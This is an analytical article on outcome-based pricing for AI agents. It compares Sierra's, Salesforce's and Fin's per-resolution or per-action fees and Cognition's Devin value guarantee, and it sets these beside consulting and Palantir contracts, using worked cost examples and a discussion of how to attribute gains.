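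Sierra also expects outcomes to keep their value as computing gets cheaper, because a retained subscriber is worth the same whatever the model costs. Yet in March 2026 Taylor predicted that falling model costs would push the price of a customer-service call toward one cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026). Both predictions could come true, because the value of a result limits what a customer will pay, but competition can push the price far below that limit. Prices for routine resolutions seem especially likely to fall, since HubSpot already charges 50 cents for one. Sierra keeps any savings on computing only until a customer negotiates a lower rate.

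Taylor forecast in July that corporate IT teams would focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months. That period has more than half a year left, and almost any increase in interest would fulfil the forecast. In the same CNBC interview, Chang reports, Taylor predicted that businesses would soon stop tracking token costs closely because outside providers were taking over the job. If he is right, paying by the token would become less of a nuisance, and businesses would have one less reason to switch. The change could also be slow because some customers told OpenAI that they preferred token prices to a single price per task.

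### Fast growth, with several possible causes

Sierra's annualized revenue has grown about fifteenfold in less than two years. Sacra estimated the figures for the end of 2024 and May 2026, and Sierra announced the others.

| Date | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $26 million |
| November 2025 | $100 million |
| Early 2026 | More than $150 million |
| May 2026 | $200 million |
| October 2026 | More than $400 million |

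Sierra's explanations for this growth have varied. When it announced the $100 million, Sierra put pricing last in a list of five things that set it apart. Its *Year two in review*, from early 2026, credits its platform, its close work with customers and more valuable uses such as mortgages, and doesn't mention pricing. The November 2026 announcement lists pricing first among three reasons.

By October 2025 Sierra's agents were handling more conversations by voice than by text, which let the company compete for call-centre work. In July 2026 it launched Horizon, whose agents make calls and send follow-up texts over weeks or months, for example to refinance a loan. Demand for support agents was also rising across the market. Sacra estimates that Decagon, a direct competitor, more than doubled its annualized revenue between the end of 2025 and August 2026.

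The company behind Fin also charges by results, but its total revenue was growing by only 27% a year when Salesforce bought it, according to Sacra. That total includes an older business selling seats, so its growth isn't directly comparable with Sierra's. A better test would be to offer similar customers either outcome or usage prices at random and compare how many sign up and stay. Sierra hasn't disclosed how much of its revenue comes from outcomes and how much from conversation volume.

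Investors are betting heavily that the growth will continue. The November funding round values Sierra at $30 billion, about 75 times its annualized revenue, while Salesforce paid about nine times annualized revenue for Fin.

### Taylor's two roles

Taylor became chair of OpenAI's board in November 2023, while he was preparing to launch Sierra. He told Robison (2024), in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself*, that the OpenAI role concerned governance rather than daily operations and that the two companies did not compete directly. He also offered to step back from decisions "whenever there is a potential for overlap". Reid Hoffman, an investor with stakes in other AI start-ups, had left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

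OpenAI's support deals now overlap with Sierra's, so a company that wants to pay for each resolved conversation could buy from either business. Sierra is also OpenAI's customer. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Sierra's agents combine models from OpenAI and Anthropic with its own additions. If OpenAI raised its token prices, Sierra's costs could rise while its negotiated fees stayed the same. If OpenAI undercut those fees, Sierra could lose customers.

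Taylor has also predicted that companies making models will end up with relatively low margins, like cloud providers. Speaking as Sierra's founder, Taylor told The Information that agent companies would be more like software firms, which usually have healthy margins. If Taylor is right, OpenAI has a strong reason to sell finished agents itself and compete with Sierra.

Boards usually handle such conflicts by having the director disclose them, leave the room during the discussion and not vote, as Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School explained to Fortune (2023). Neither Taylor nor OpenAI seems to have announced a more specific policy since the 2024 interview, or said whether Taylor has stepped back from decisions about the support deals. There is no evidence that Taylor influenced those deals, and OpenAI's managers may well set such prices without asking the board. Taylor could sit out a vote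 on support pricing and still take part in broader decisions that affect what Sierra pays for its models, such as how much computing OpenAI buys.

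## Salesforce: from a fee per conversation to a share of the gain

Before Salesforce bought Fin, which charged for each resolved conversation, it had tried other ways of charging for its own AI agents, Agentforce. It first charged for each conversation, then added a fee for each action in May 2025. By August 2026 it was also negotiating contracts that would pay it based on the revenue its agents added or the costs they saved.

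### Two dollars for every conversation

Agentforce launched at $2 per conversation. According to TNW, each charge covered a 24-hour session. Suppose a subscriber asks an internet provider's agent about a double charge on Monday, doesn't get it resolved, and tries again on Wednesday. The provider owes $4 and still has to pay the employee who issues the refund. In Stripe's *Pricing AI products*, Aisling O'Reilly, who leads pricing for Fin, says one reason to charge by resolution is that a business whose agent fails would otherwise pay once for the agent and again for the human.

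Adam Mansfield of the advisory firm UpperEdge describes customers' "sticker shock" at the price and their doubts about what counted as a conversation. Two dollars is a lot for a simple question. On Salesforce's earnings call on 26 August (Salesforce, 2026), its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that the US Army's human resources command expected up to 55 million Agentforce conversations a month. At $2 each, that many would cost $110 million a month, though a customer that large would surely negotiate a discount.

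Customers also found the bill impossible to forecast, according to TNW. Fin's price doesn't solve that problem, because a business paying per resolution has to predict how many people the AI will satisfy, while one paying per conversation has to predict only how many will ask for help. O'Reilly told Stripe that the loss of predictability and control was the biggest challenge of outcome-based pricing.

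### Ten cents for every action

In May 2025 Salesforce introduced Flex Credits, which it sells in packs of 100,000 for $500. An action uses 20 credits, so it costs 10 cents. Constellation Research's *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits* (2025) defines an action as a specific task, such as updating a record or answering a question, and notes that one conversation can contain several actions.

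Salesforce (2025) announced that the credits would tie a customer's spending to "measurable, valuable AI-driven results". That is a generous description of usage-based pricing. TNW points out that a failed action still costs 10 cents. Customers also pay for successful actions that don't resolve the conversation. If the agent finds the subscriber's account, checks the last bill and records the complaint, the provider owes 30 cents, even though the subscriber still doesn't have a refund.

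The credits make short, simple conversations much cheaper. The old $2 fee costs less only when a conversation takes more than 20 actions. Mansfield wrote that the $2 option remained available after the change and might still suit some customers.

Customers who try the credits often buy more. Miguel Milano, Salesforce's president and chief operating officer, said on the August call that half of Agentforce bookings came from customers refilling their credits.

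### One workload, four bills

Suppose a business has 100,000 conversations a month, each with three actions, and the agent resolves 60% of them. That rate is realistic, since Salesforce's own help agent resolves 64%. The table compares Salesforce's two list prices with Fin's 99 cents and with a share of the savings. The last row assumes that each resolution saves $6 of an employee's time, as in earlier examples, and that the seller receives 10% of the saving. Salesforce has not published a rate for sharing savings.

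| What the business pays for | Quantity | Bill | Cost per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, at $2 | 100,000 | $200,000 | $3.33 |
| Actions, at 10 cents | 300,000 | $30,000 | 50 cents |
| Resolutions, at 99 cents | 60,000 | $59,400 | 99 cents |
| 10% of the savings | $360,000 saved | $36,000 | 60 cents |

Paying by the action is cheapest here because the conversations are short and the agent usually succeeds. With six actions in each conversation, the action bill would double to $60,000, slightly more than Fin's price. With three actions but a success rate of only 20%, the business would still pay $30,000 for actions, compared with $19,800 for resolutions. In general, paying by the action costs less than paying 99 cents per resolution if:

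actions per conversation < 9.9 × success rate

Charging per action compares worse if the agent keeps trying when it is stuck. If resolved conversations took two actions each and failed ones took seven, the customer would pay $40,000 for actions, including $28,000 for conversations the agent didn't resolve.

Improvements to the agent have the opposite effect. If the success rate rose from 60% to 80% and each conversation still took three actions, the bill for actions would stay at $30,000, while the bill for resolutions would rise to $79,200. A customer that pays by the action therefore keeps the benefit of a better agent.

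Employees still have to finish the other 40,000 conversations, at $6 each. If Fin resolved about six percentage points more conversations than Agentforce, it would be cheaper overall, even though it costs nearly twice as much per resolution.

### Benioff's argument for a share of the revenue

On the August call, Benioff said customers wanted to pay in several ways, including by user, by usage and by business outcome, and that Salesforce was too big to offer only one. PYMNTS, summarizing a report by The Information, describes custom contracts in which the fee depends on how much Agentforce helps salespeople sell or cuts customer service costs.

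Benioff was most enthusiastic about charging for added revenue. He said a seller that charges for completed phone calls might ask for a dollar, but Salesforce wanted to be able to tell a customer, "give us $2 because we made you 20", or 40. A $2 fee would be 5% to 10% of the added revenue.

机器之心Pro notes that an agent that makes 1,000 calls may sell very little. Like Sierra's case against charging for usage, this is a reasonable objection to charging for calls.

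But the same added revenue brings some customers much less profit than others. A shop that keeps 10 cents of each dollar in sales would earn $2 from an extra $20 of revenue and owe all of it to Salesforce. A software company that keeps 80 cents would have $14 left after paying the same fee. Charging a share of profit would be fairer, but Salesforce and the customer would have to agree on which of the customer's costs to subtract.

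Benioff also said payment for business outcomes had "never been true before in enterprise software". But later in the same call, he described other software companies that earned "huge prices" by taking a percentage of the revenue they generated. 机器之心Pro reports that Palantir, which builds data software for large organizations, has for years combined fixed fees and usage charges with payments for results.

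Milano gave an example of a possible deal. A large US digital platform uses Agentforce to contact merchants who have registered but aren't selling anything. The agent has about 1,500 interactions a day. The platform hadn't wanted to make a large purchase upfront, so it tried the agent first. Six months later, Salesforce was offering it a choice between an outcome-based contract and an unlimited-use agreement.

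Milano called the platform a "$40 million customer" and said an outcome contract would be a "monster deal". Wilkinson (2026) warns in *Salesforce's Outcome-Based Pricing* that a successful agent could cost a buyer more than traditional software unless the buyer sets firm limits. A maximum annual fee would be one such limit.

### Why sales rise for other reasons

Some dormant merchants would start selling again without hearing from an AI, perhaps because Christmas was coming, the platform had advertised, or its website had become easier to use. Stripe's guide to outcome-based pricing, as quoted by PYMNTS, warns that a successful outcome "could stem from product tweaks, marketing campaigns or seasonality". Finextra's *Beyond Outcomes* adds new sales commissions and a pandemic to the list, and calls outcome-based pricing "almost impossible to do".

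Stripe is less pessimistic. My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* (2026) summarizes Stripe's guide as setting three tests for an outcome: it must be measurable, both sides must agree that it came from the product, and the buyer must be able to check the count. A merchant's first sale easily passes the first and last tests because it appears in the platform's own records. Salesforce, rather than the buyer, would need a right to inspect those records. Getting both sides to agree that the sale came from the product is much harder.

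Stripe's *SaaS pricing and packaging strategy* recommends charging by outcome for products with obvious results, such as payment processing and recruitment, and warns that this fails when a product's effects are diffuse. By that standard, an agent that contacts individual merchants suits outcome pricing better than software that helps a sales team in general. Stripe's *AI pricing models* advises young companies to start with simpler pricing and notes that sellers to large businesses sometimes add outcome fees once they have the data. Salesforce's negotiations with the platform followed that order, but six months of usage data can't show how many merchants would have returned anyway.

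### Three ways to measure the gain

Suppose the platform has 50,000 dormant merchants at the start of December. The agent contacts 45,000 of them, and the platform leaves a random 5,000 alone. During the month, 6% of the contacted merchants return, compared with 5% of the others. In the summer, before the platform had the agent, 3% returned each month. Each returning merchant brings the platform $200 in revenue, and Salesforce receives 10% of the gain. The three usual methods of measuring that gain give very different fees.

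| Method | Merchants credited to the agent | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: compare with the summer rate of 3% | 1,350 | $27,000 |
| Holdout group: compare with the merchants left alone | 450 | $9,000 |
| Agreed rule: count every contacted merchant who returns | 2,700 | $54,000 |

The baseline is simple and needs no experiment, but in this example the agent gets credit for the effect of the Christmas season. Using the previous December as the baseline would help account for the season, but not for a new advertising campaign. A baseline can also be unfair to the seller. If a recession had cut the normal return rate to 2% and the agent had raised it to 3%, the summer baseline would show no gain. Baselines also become less relevant with time, since after three years of using the agent nobody can say what the platform's sales would have been without it.

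A randomized holdout group is the most reliable of the three because the season affects both groups equally. As in the Sierra example, the platform has to offer both groups the same discounts. Stripe's *Pricing experiments* similarly advises changing only the price when testing prices.

Chance can still distort the result. With 5,000 merchants in the holdout group, the one-point gain has a margin of error of about 0.64 points, so the fee that reflects the agent's true effect could be from about $3,200 to $14,800. Combining six similar months would reduce the margin to about a quarter of a point. By leaving 5,000 merchants alone, the platform also gives up about 50 returning merchants and $10,000 of revenue, slightly more than the fee it is trying to measure. It would make sense to run the test for a few months and then repeat it occasionally.

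Holdout groups work less well for AI that helps salespeople. A company may have only 100 salespeople, with very different results, and they may compete for the same customers. If the salespeople with AI win deals that their colleagues would otherwise have closed, the test will show a large gain even though the company has sold nothing extra.

An agreed rule avoids most monthly arguments. The contract might count any merchant who makes a sale within 30 days of talking to the agent. This rule is easy to apply, but it gives Salesforce credit for merchants who were about to return anyway, and a reason to contact them first. The platform could correct for this by lowering the rate, as with Sierra's flat fee for saved subscribers. Here the agent caused one in six of the returns it would get credit for, so a fee of about 1.7% of the counted revenue would equal 10% of the true gain. For most large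 contracts, an agreed rule with a rate based on a holdout test is probably best.

Even a perfect experiment can't show how two companies should divide a gain that needed both of them. My AskAI describes a customer, Edel Optics, that connected its own user data to the AI agent. The success rate rose by about 50 percentage points, producing around 2,000 more resolutions a month. Another seller, charging $1.50 per resolution, would have charged $3,000 a month for them. My AskAI charges by the ticket and uses the case to argue against its competitors, but it's fair to ask who should keep the gain. Those resolutions required both the agent and the customer's data, so the two companies can only negotiate how to split the improvement.

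### Adobe's simpler promise

The Information reported on 21 April 2026 that Adobe, which makes design and marketing software, would start charging for AI agents only when they worked. The article contrasted this with Salesforce, Workday and other companies that had moved from flat subscriptions to usage-based pricing. Adobe's plan sounds closer to a price per completed task than to a share of added sales. If so, it avoids most of the attribution problem, but Adobe still has to define when an agent has worked.

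### How much this matters to Salesforce

Payment by results is still a small part of Salesforce's business. S&P Global (2026), summarizing a conference around the start of September, reports that Salesforce was expanding usage-based and outcome-based pricing while keeping more than 95% of its revenue ratable, or recorded evenly over the life of a contract. On the August call, Salesforce put Agentforce's annualized revenue at $1.5 billion, about 3% of the total revenue it expects this year.

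Selling more expensive seats is also an easier way for Salesforce to charge more for AI. Milano said that only 5% of the people who use its sales and service software had moved to the premium editions, which cost 60% to 80% more. Moving another 5% would raise seat revenue from those products by roughly 3% to 4%, without any argument over who caused a sale. Customers need a premium edition to use Claudeforce, a new product that lets them work with Salesforce through Anthropic's Claude.

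Salesforce reported its next results on 2 December. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives quarterly revenue of $11.6 billion, up 13% from a year earlier, and a forecast of 8% to 10% growth for the following quarter. Wheatley reported that the forecast disappointed investors, and the shares fell by more than 10%.

The results also made Agentforce's income harder to follow. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) found that Salesforce had left out Agentforce's revenue and pointed investors to the number of tasks its AI had completed, which rose to 7.2 billion from 4 billion the quarter before. In August, Salesforce had reported 3.2 billion for that earlier quarter. *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the 4 billion as a restated figure and notes that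 the count covers AI features as well as agents.

Counting tasks is much closer to counting completed phone calls, Benioff's example, than to measuring the revenue those calls produce. Investors can't tell from the count how much Salesforce earns from outcome-based contracts, or how much its customers gain from them. Salesforce doesn't seem to have announced which contract the merchant platform chose.

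## Cognition: a guarantee on the value of coding work

A support conversation is either resolved or not, so a seller can charge a fixed price for each success. Coding tasks vary far more in size. An agent might correct a typo or move an old payment system to a new database, and one price for both would make little sense. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, charges for usage instead. But in June 2026 it began promising large customers that Devin's work would be worth at least what they spent on it. If the work is worth less, Cognition gives them the difference in credits, up to $10 million.

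### From a session to a credit

Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, announced the promise on 4 June. According to Wu (2026), in *AI should earn its keep*, it works like this:

1. Devin finishes a session, which is one piece of work that an engineer has given it.
2. Another AI agent reviews the session and decides whether the output was useful. If it wasn't, the session counts for nothing.
3. If the output was useful, the reviewer estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed to produce it.
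4. Near the end of the customer's annual contract, Cognition converts the hours to dollars at a "standard global rate" and compares the total with the customer's spending on Devin.
5. If the total is lower, Cognition issues credits.

Suppose a bank spends $2 million on Devin in a year, the reviewer counts 15,000 hours, and the rate is $100 an hour. All three figures are invented. By this measure the work is worth $1.5 million, so the bank receives $500,000 in credits.

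The rate matters as much as the hours. At $134 an hour, the same work would be worth just over $2 million and the bank would get nothing. *Devin Bills By The Hour*, a newsletter article from September, points out that Cognition has never published the rate. A single global rate also suits some customers better than others. If the bank's own engineers cost $50 an hour, 15,000 hours of their work would have cost $750,000, half the value Cognition assigns to those hours.

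Cognition bills by usage, which it counts in "Agent Compute Units" (Cognition, *Do it all with Devin*, 2026). The newsletter describes Cognition as selling engineering by the hour, but the hours affect only the guarantee.

### Which work counts

Most coding sessions end in a pull request, a proposed change that the customer's engineers check before merging it into their program. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), the technical post behind the guarantee, explains that a session counts if the engineers merge at least one of its pull requests. Otherwise it counts for nothing, even if they learned something useful from it.

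This is a good test because the buyer's own staff apply it, whereas Zendesk, as the seller, uses its own AI judge to decide what counts as a success. The rule is less clear for a session with several pull requests. If the engineers merge one and reject four, the whole session seems to count under the technical post, but Wu's announcement could be read as excluding it.

Some sessions are useful even though they produce no pull request, such as when Devin looks for security holes or works out what caused a bug. Cognition uses an AI classifier to filter the sessions without a pull request, and it discards between 1% and 20% of them, depending on the customer. It removes sessions in which Devin lacked the access it needed or asked a question that nobody answered. Of the 233 sessions in Cognition's test data, 63 had no pull request, so the classifier affects how a large share of the work is counted.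 Cognition has tested the classifier much less thoroughly than its estimates of hours, and gives no accuracy figure for it.

A merged change can also contain a bug that takes days to find and fix. Cognition acknowledges that Devin's contribution would then be negative and that the filter would miss it. Fin cancels some charges afterwards, but Cognition describes no similar correction.

### Estimating the hours

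The reviewer sees the user's messages, everything Devin did, any resulting code and information about the rest of the customer's program. Its instructions are to imagine how a human would have done the work and to ignore Devin's detours and failed attempts. If a user reports a bug without suggesting a cause, the estimate includes the time to find the cause. If the user provides a detailed plan, the estimate includes only the time to carry it out. The imaginary engineer already has the right skills, so Cognition claims no credit for the weeks someone might have spent learning a new programming language.

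To test the reviewer, Cognition asked 126 users to estimate how long some of their recent sessions would have taken without Devin. The users gave estimates for 258 sessions. Cognition used 25 of these sessions to improve the reviewer's instructions and the other 233 for the test.

The reviewer's estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the users' on a logarithmic scale. This scale measures errors as ratios, so guessing two hours for a four-hour task is as bad as guessing 20 for a 40-hour task. The correlation means that the reviewer's estimates account for roughly half the variation in the users'. The number of lines of code changed accounts for only 27%, in the 129 sessions for which Cognition had that data.

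Individual estimates are still rough. About half were within a factor of two of the user's figure, and errors by a factor of two or three were common. Cognition argues that these errors cancel out over many sessions. That is true of random errors, but not of a bias that shifts every estimate in the same direction, which a correlation can't reveal. If the reviewer doubled every estimate, the correlation would still be 0.74, but the bank would lose its credit.

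Cognition did in fact roughly double the estimates. The AI's raw figures were consistently lower than the users', so Cognition fitted a correction:

corrected hours = 2.28 × (raw hours)^0.923

The correction raises a raw estimate of four hours to about 8.2. Multiplying every estimate by 2.08 works almost as well. Cognition doesn't say which sessions it used to fit the correction, but its statistics suggest that they were the 233 test sessions. If so, the correction was bound to remove the average bias in those sessions, and the test can't show that it would do the same for a new customer.

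Another bias favours the customer, because the reviewer underestimates the total hours. Even after the correction, the users' estimates added up to 1.4 times the reviewer's total. Cognition gives the example of a session that the reviewer estimates at two hours but is equally likely to be worth one or four. Two is the midpoint by ratio, but the average is 2.5. Cognition left the underestimate in place to be conservative.

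The table shows how much these choices would matter to the bank. The last row also subtracts the time that the customer's engineers spend instructing Devin and checking its work, which Cognition doesn't appear to do. The 3,000 hours are invented.

| How the hours are counted | Hours | Value at $100 an hour | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition's method | 15,000 | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Without the correction (divided by 2.08) | 7,200 | $720,000 | $1.28 million |
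| Scaled up to match the users' total | 21,000 | $2.1 million | None |
| Cognition's method, minus 3,000 hours of supervision | 12,000 | $1.2 million | $800,000 |

Supervision can take a lot of time. *Devin Bills By The Hour* cites an analysis of 1,110 written responses from Google's engineers, which found that they often used the time they saved on writing code to check it.

### Can users remember how long work takes?

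The correction makes the reviewer agree with users' estimates of work that the users never did by hand. Cognition warns that the users it interviewed knew who was interviewing them, that volunteers may be unusually keen on Devin, and that failed sessions may be underrepresented.

People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools. According to METR (2026), the developers overestimated the tools' effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. AI agents are much better now, so the 19% figure is out of date. But it is no easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, and it may be harder for someone who rarely works without it.

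In February 2026 METR published a study that used a method similar to Cognition's, but for research rather than billing. METR collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in January. One AI model summarized the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR then divided that estimate by the time the staff had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed a message. The tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person.

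Cognition compares its reviewer with METR's and with an earlier test in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025).

| Who estimated the time | Information available | Compared with | Tasks | Correlation (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition's reviewer | The full session | Users' estimates | 233 | 0.74 |
| METR's reviewer | A summary and the code changes | Staff estimates | 34 | 0.83 |
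| Anthropic's Claude | The task's title and description | Recorded time | 1,000 | 0.46 |
| Developers in Anthropic's test | The task and the surrounding code | Recorded time | 1,000 | 0.67 |

Cognition attributes its advantage over Claude to having much more information about each session. That probably explains part of the gap, but Claude also faced a harder test, because it had to predict how long the work took, not how long someone remembered it taking. METR's sample is too small to show that its reviewer was better than Cognition's.

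METR's AI reviewer usually gave longer times than the staff did, while Cognition's raw AI estimates were too short, even though the two reviewers had broadly similar instructions. METR's also tended to count work as successful when someone left without complaining, much as Fin does with support conversations, and it missed cases where a later session undid the work.

### Hours saved and value gained

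METR treats its figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff became, because people use AI mainly where they expect it to help and also use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one employee, the equivalent of 3.5 would not have happened without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such work "Cadillac tasks" because the time AI saves on them greatly exceeds the value it adds. Suppose a team has Devin build a dashboard that would have taken an engineer 40 hours. At $100 an hour, Cognition counts $4,000 of value. If the team would never have paid more than $500 for the dashboard, that figure is at least $3,500 too high. METR found a similar gap in its survey of 349 technical workers. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI but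 producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question.

Cognition accepts that hours don't measure business value. The technical post contrasts an hour spent fixing a critical bug with an hour spent on a project that the company later cancels. Wu adds that the estimate doesn't replace a return-on-investment calculation, which Cognition's staff do with each customer. Cognition chose hours because nobody knows how to reliably trace revenue to individual code changes, and companies already pay engineers for their time. Hours are a sensible compromise and a better measure than tokens or lines of code.

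Saved hours are worth money only if the company uses them. In July, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported Wu's view that companies should look for revenue growth, efficiency gains or lower costs. The article also cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 workers, half of whom said they weren't spending the time AI saved them on other strategic projects.

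Measuring work in hours can also understate its value. Cognition (2026) claims that Devin helped the clothing retailer Gap recover millions in sales that it would have lost to downtime. A fix like that might take an engineer only a day, in which case it would add $800 to the value Cognition counts.

### Who does the measuring

Cognition runs the reviewer, sets the hourly rate and decides which customers qualify. There is no sign that it has inflated the hours, but raising every estimate by a third would wipe out the bank's credit.

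The bank could ask its own engineers to estimate the hours for a random sample of sessions. But such estimates are much noisier than the yes-or-no judgements needed to audit a Zendesk bill. A rough calculation from the errors Cognition reports suggests that sampling 200 sessions would give the total to within about 20% at best, or $300,000 either way on $1.5 million. The result would still depend on the engineers' guesses.

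A more reliable check would be to choose tasks at random for engineers to do without AI, and record the time. METR tried this again from August 2025, with 57 developers. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of them withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Among the ten who had taken part in the earlier experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR believes the true saving was probably larger, because the tasks best suited to AI were missing. The bank's engineers might be just as reluctant to work without AI.

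The bank could also compare the output of its whole engineering department with a baseline. Dina (2026) reports in *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies* that in November Cognition formed an alliance with the consulting firm McKinsey, which will help customers choose projects and set a baseline for cost, speed and quality. A department that really gained 15,000 hours of work should be delivering noticeably more than its baseline, unless it hired or lost many engineers in the same year.

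McKinsey's own survey of 334 product and engineering leaders shows that results depend heavily on the customer. The top quarter of organizations more than doubled their productivity with AI, while productivity fell at 30% of organizations. A seller that guarantees the value of its agent's work therefore takes on some of the risk that the customer is badly managed. That is probably why Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee* limits the offer to large deployments that meet "technical and engagement requirements". Cognition also places staff with customers to find suitable projects and teach engineers to manage agents.

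### Credits instead of cash

The bank's $500,000 credit is worth less than $500,000 in cash. Devin delivered 75 cents of measured value for each dollar the bank spent, so at the same rate the credit buys another $375,000 of work, leaving the bank $125,000 short. Closing the gap would take about $667,000 of free usage. Wu seems to promise this in the announcement, writing that Cognition will fund a customer's usage until the value catches up, but on its product page Cognition offers only credits "to cover the gap".

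The credit would also cost Cognition less than its face value. At a gross margin of 50%, providing $500,000 of usage costs $250,000. A customer disappointed enough to leave would also have little use for a credit toward more Devin usage.

The $10 million cap on credits matters only to very large customers. A customer that spent $30 million and received $15 million of measured value would get $10 million in credits, $5 million less than its shortfall. The cap could not reduce the credits of a customer that spent $10 million or less.

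Many customers may easily get enough value from Devin to match its cost. Cognition claims that Citi, which has given Devin to 14,000 engineers, has earned a return of more than 20 times its spending. If the measured hours showed a similar return, Devin's output could fall by 90% before Cognition owed Citi a credit. The guarantee offers much more to a customer that barely breaks even on Devin, if that customer qualifies.

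The guarantee gives Cognition a reason to make Devin cheaper to use. If the bank could get the same 15,000 hours of work for $1.5 million instead of $2 million, Cognition would owe it no credit and the bank would save $500,000 in cash. Fin charges a fixed price per resolution, so its seller keeps such savings.

Wu hoped that other AI companies would make similar commitments. GitHub's *Copilot impact dashboard adds a return on investment section* (2026) describes a smaller step from August, a report that shows a customer's AI spending alongside its output. The report may help a manager decide whether to renew, but it doesn't entitle the customer to any payment when the figures are bad.

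As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of Cognition paying a credit. That is only weak evidence that Devin has met the target for every customer, because a customer that signed an annual contract in June won't reach the comparison until around spring 2027. Existing customers could also join the programme, and some of their contracts may already have ended, but neither Cognition nor the customer would have much reason to publicize a shortfall.

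## Consulting and engine maintenance: older contracts that pay for results

McKinsey, which helps Cognition's customers set a baseline, ties some of its fees to results. Consultants charged this way before AI agents existed, and Rolls-Royce has charged airlines by the flying hour since the 1960s. Rolls-Royce has given researchers the data to test whether such a contract improves the seller's work.

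### A quarter of McKinsey's fees

Consultants have traditionally based their fees on a project's scope and length, and partly on the hours worked. In November 2025, Michael Birshan, who runs McKinsey in the UK, Ireland and Israel, told reporters that clients were instead naming the outcome they wanted. The fee then depends mostly on what McKinsey delivers. Business Insider's *AI is reshaping how McKinsey makes money* reports that about a quarter of the firm's global fees come from such arrangements.

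Less than a quarter of McKinsey's fees depend on results, because its results-based contracts also have some fixed components. If more than half of the fees in those contracts depend on results, the share of McKinsey's total fees at risk is between an eighth and a quarter.

Kate Smaje, who leads McKinsey's technology and AI work, told Business Insider that AI projects suit this kind of fee because clients are making "big career bets" and like a consultant who shares the risk. The fee also benefits McKinsey when AI speeds up its work. According to Hunt Scanlon's *McKinsey Continues to Deliver Value; It Just Charges Differently for it Now*, McKinsey's employees report that AI saves them up to 30% of the time they spend finding and combining information. Billing by results lets a firm keep that saving rather than lose revenue from the hours it no longer bills.

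### Building a fee from savings

Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on customer support and hires a consultant to reduce the cost. The contract might contain these terms, all of them invented:

| Term | Figure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $50 million | The cost the two sides expect without the project |
| Target | $4 million of savings | Below this, the consultant gets only the floor |
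| Share | 20% of first-year savings | Sets the fee once savings reach the target |
| Floor | $500,000 | The consultant receives at least this much |
| Cap | $2 million | The client never pays more than this |

A year later the department costs $42 million. An auditor verifies the $8 million in savings, and the consultant earns 20% of that, or $1.6 million.

The floor helps pay the consultant's staff if the project fails. These contracts usually still include some fixed payment, according to the Miami Herald. The cap protects the client from a huge bill if the savings are easy to achieve, but the consultant earns nothing extra for savings beyond $10 million. The fee also jumps at the target, from the $500,000 floor at $3.9 million of savings to $800,000 at $4 million. A consultant who is $100,000 short in December therefore has a strong reason to push a few bills into January.

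The client and the consultant are most likely to disagree about the baseline. The client might point out that it had already decided to close an office before the consultant arrived, which would have saved $3 million anyway. The consultant might reply that support requests rose by 10% during the year, so the department would have cost more without the project.

| Baseline used | Savings | 20% share | Fee after the cap |
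|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's cost, $50 million | $8 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Minus the office, $47 million | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Plus 10% more requests, $55 million | $13 million | $2.6 million | $2 million |
| Both changes, $51.7 million | $9.7 million | $1.94 million | $1.94 million |

The client's version lowers the baseline by only 6% but the fee by 37.5%. Before any floor or cap applies, the relationship is:

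percentage change in fee = percentage change in baseline × (baseline ÷ savings)

In this example, the baseline is 6.25 times the savings, so a 1% error in the baseline changes the fee by 6.25%. If the project had saved only $2 million, the same error would change a plain 20% share by 25%. Arguments over the baseline matter most when the savings are small compared with the total cost. The two sides can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing in advance how to adjust for planned closures and the number of requests.

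The contracts can't provide for everything that might affect a client's results. AI Directory's *AI pushes consultancies toward outcome-based fees*, summarizing a Financial Times report, gives war as an example of something no consultant controls. Salesforce could use a holdout group to measure merchants' sales, but that method isn't much help when the client has only one support department.

### Palantir, between software and consulting

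Palantir sells software that connects a large organization's data to its everyday decisions, and it sends engineers to work inside the organization, often for months. Palantir's own documents suggest that fixed fees dominate its contracts, although 机器之心Pro describes the contracts as a mix of fixed fees, usage charges and payments for results.

Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, describes contract prices as "generally fixed". A contract can also include variable payments based on objective or subjective criteria, but Palantir doesn't disclose how much revenue comes from them.

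Palantir's (2026) price list for the British public sector shows the usage charges. Customers can buy usage packages worth between £1,000 and £2.5 million, which they must use within the year. An engineer costs £175,000 per quarter, and maintaining a single application of the software costs between £22,362 and £67,086 per quarter. Palantir labels all of these legacy services for customers on older terms. The list has no price for a result, though a private contract could include one.

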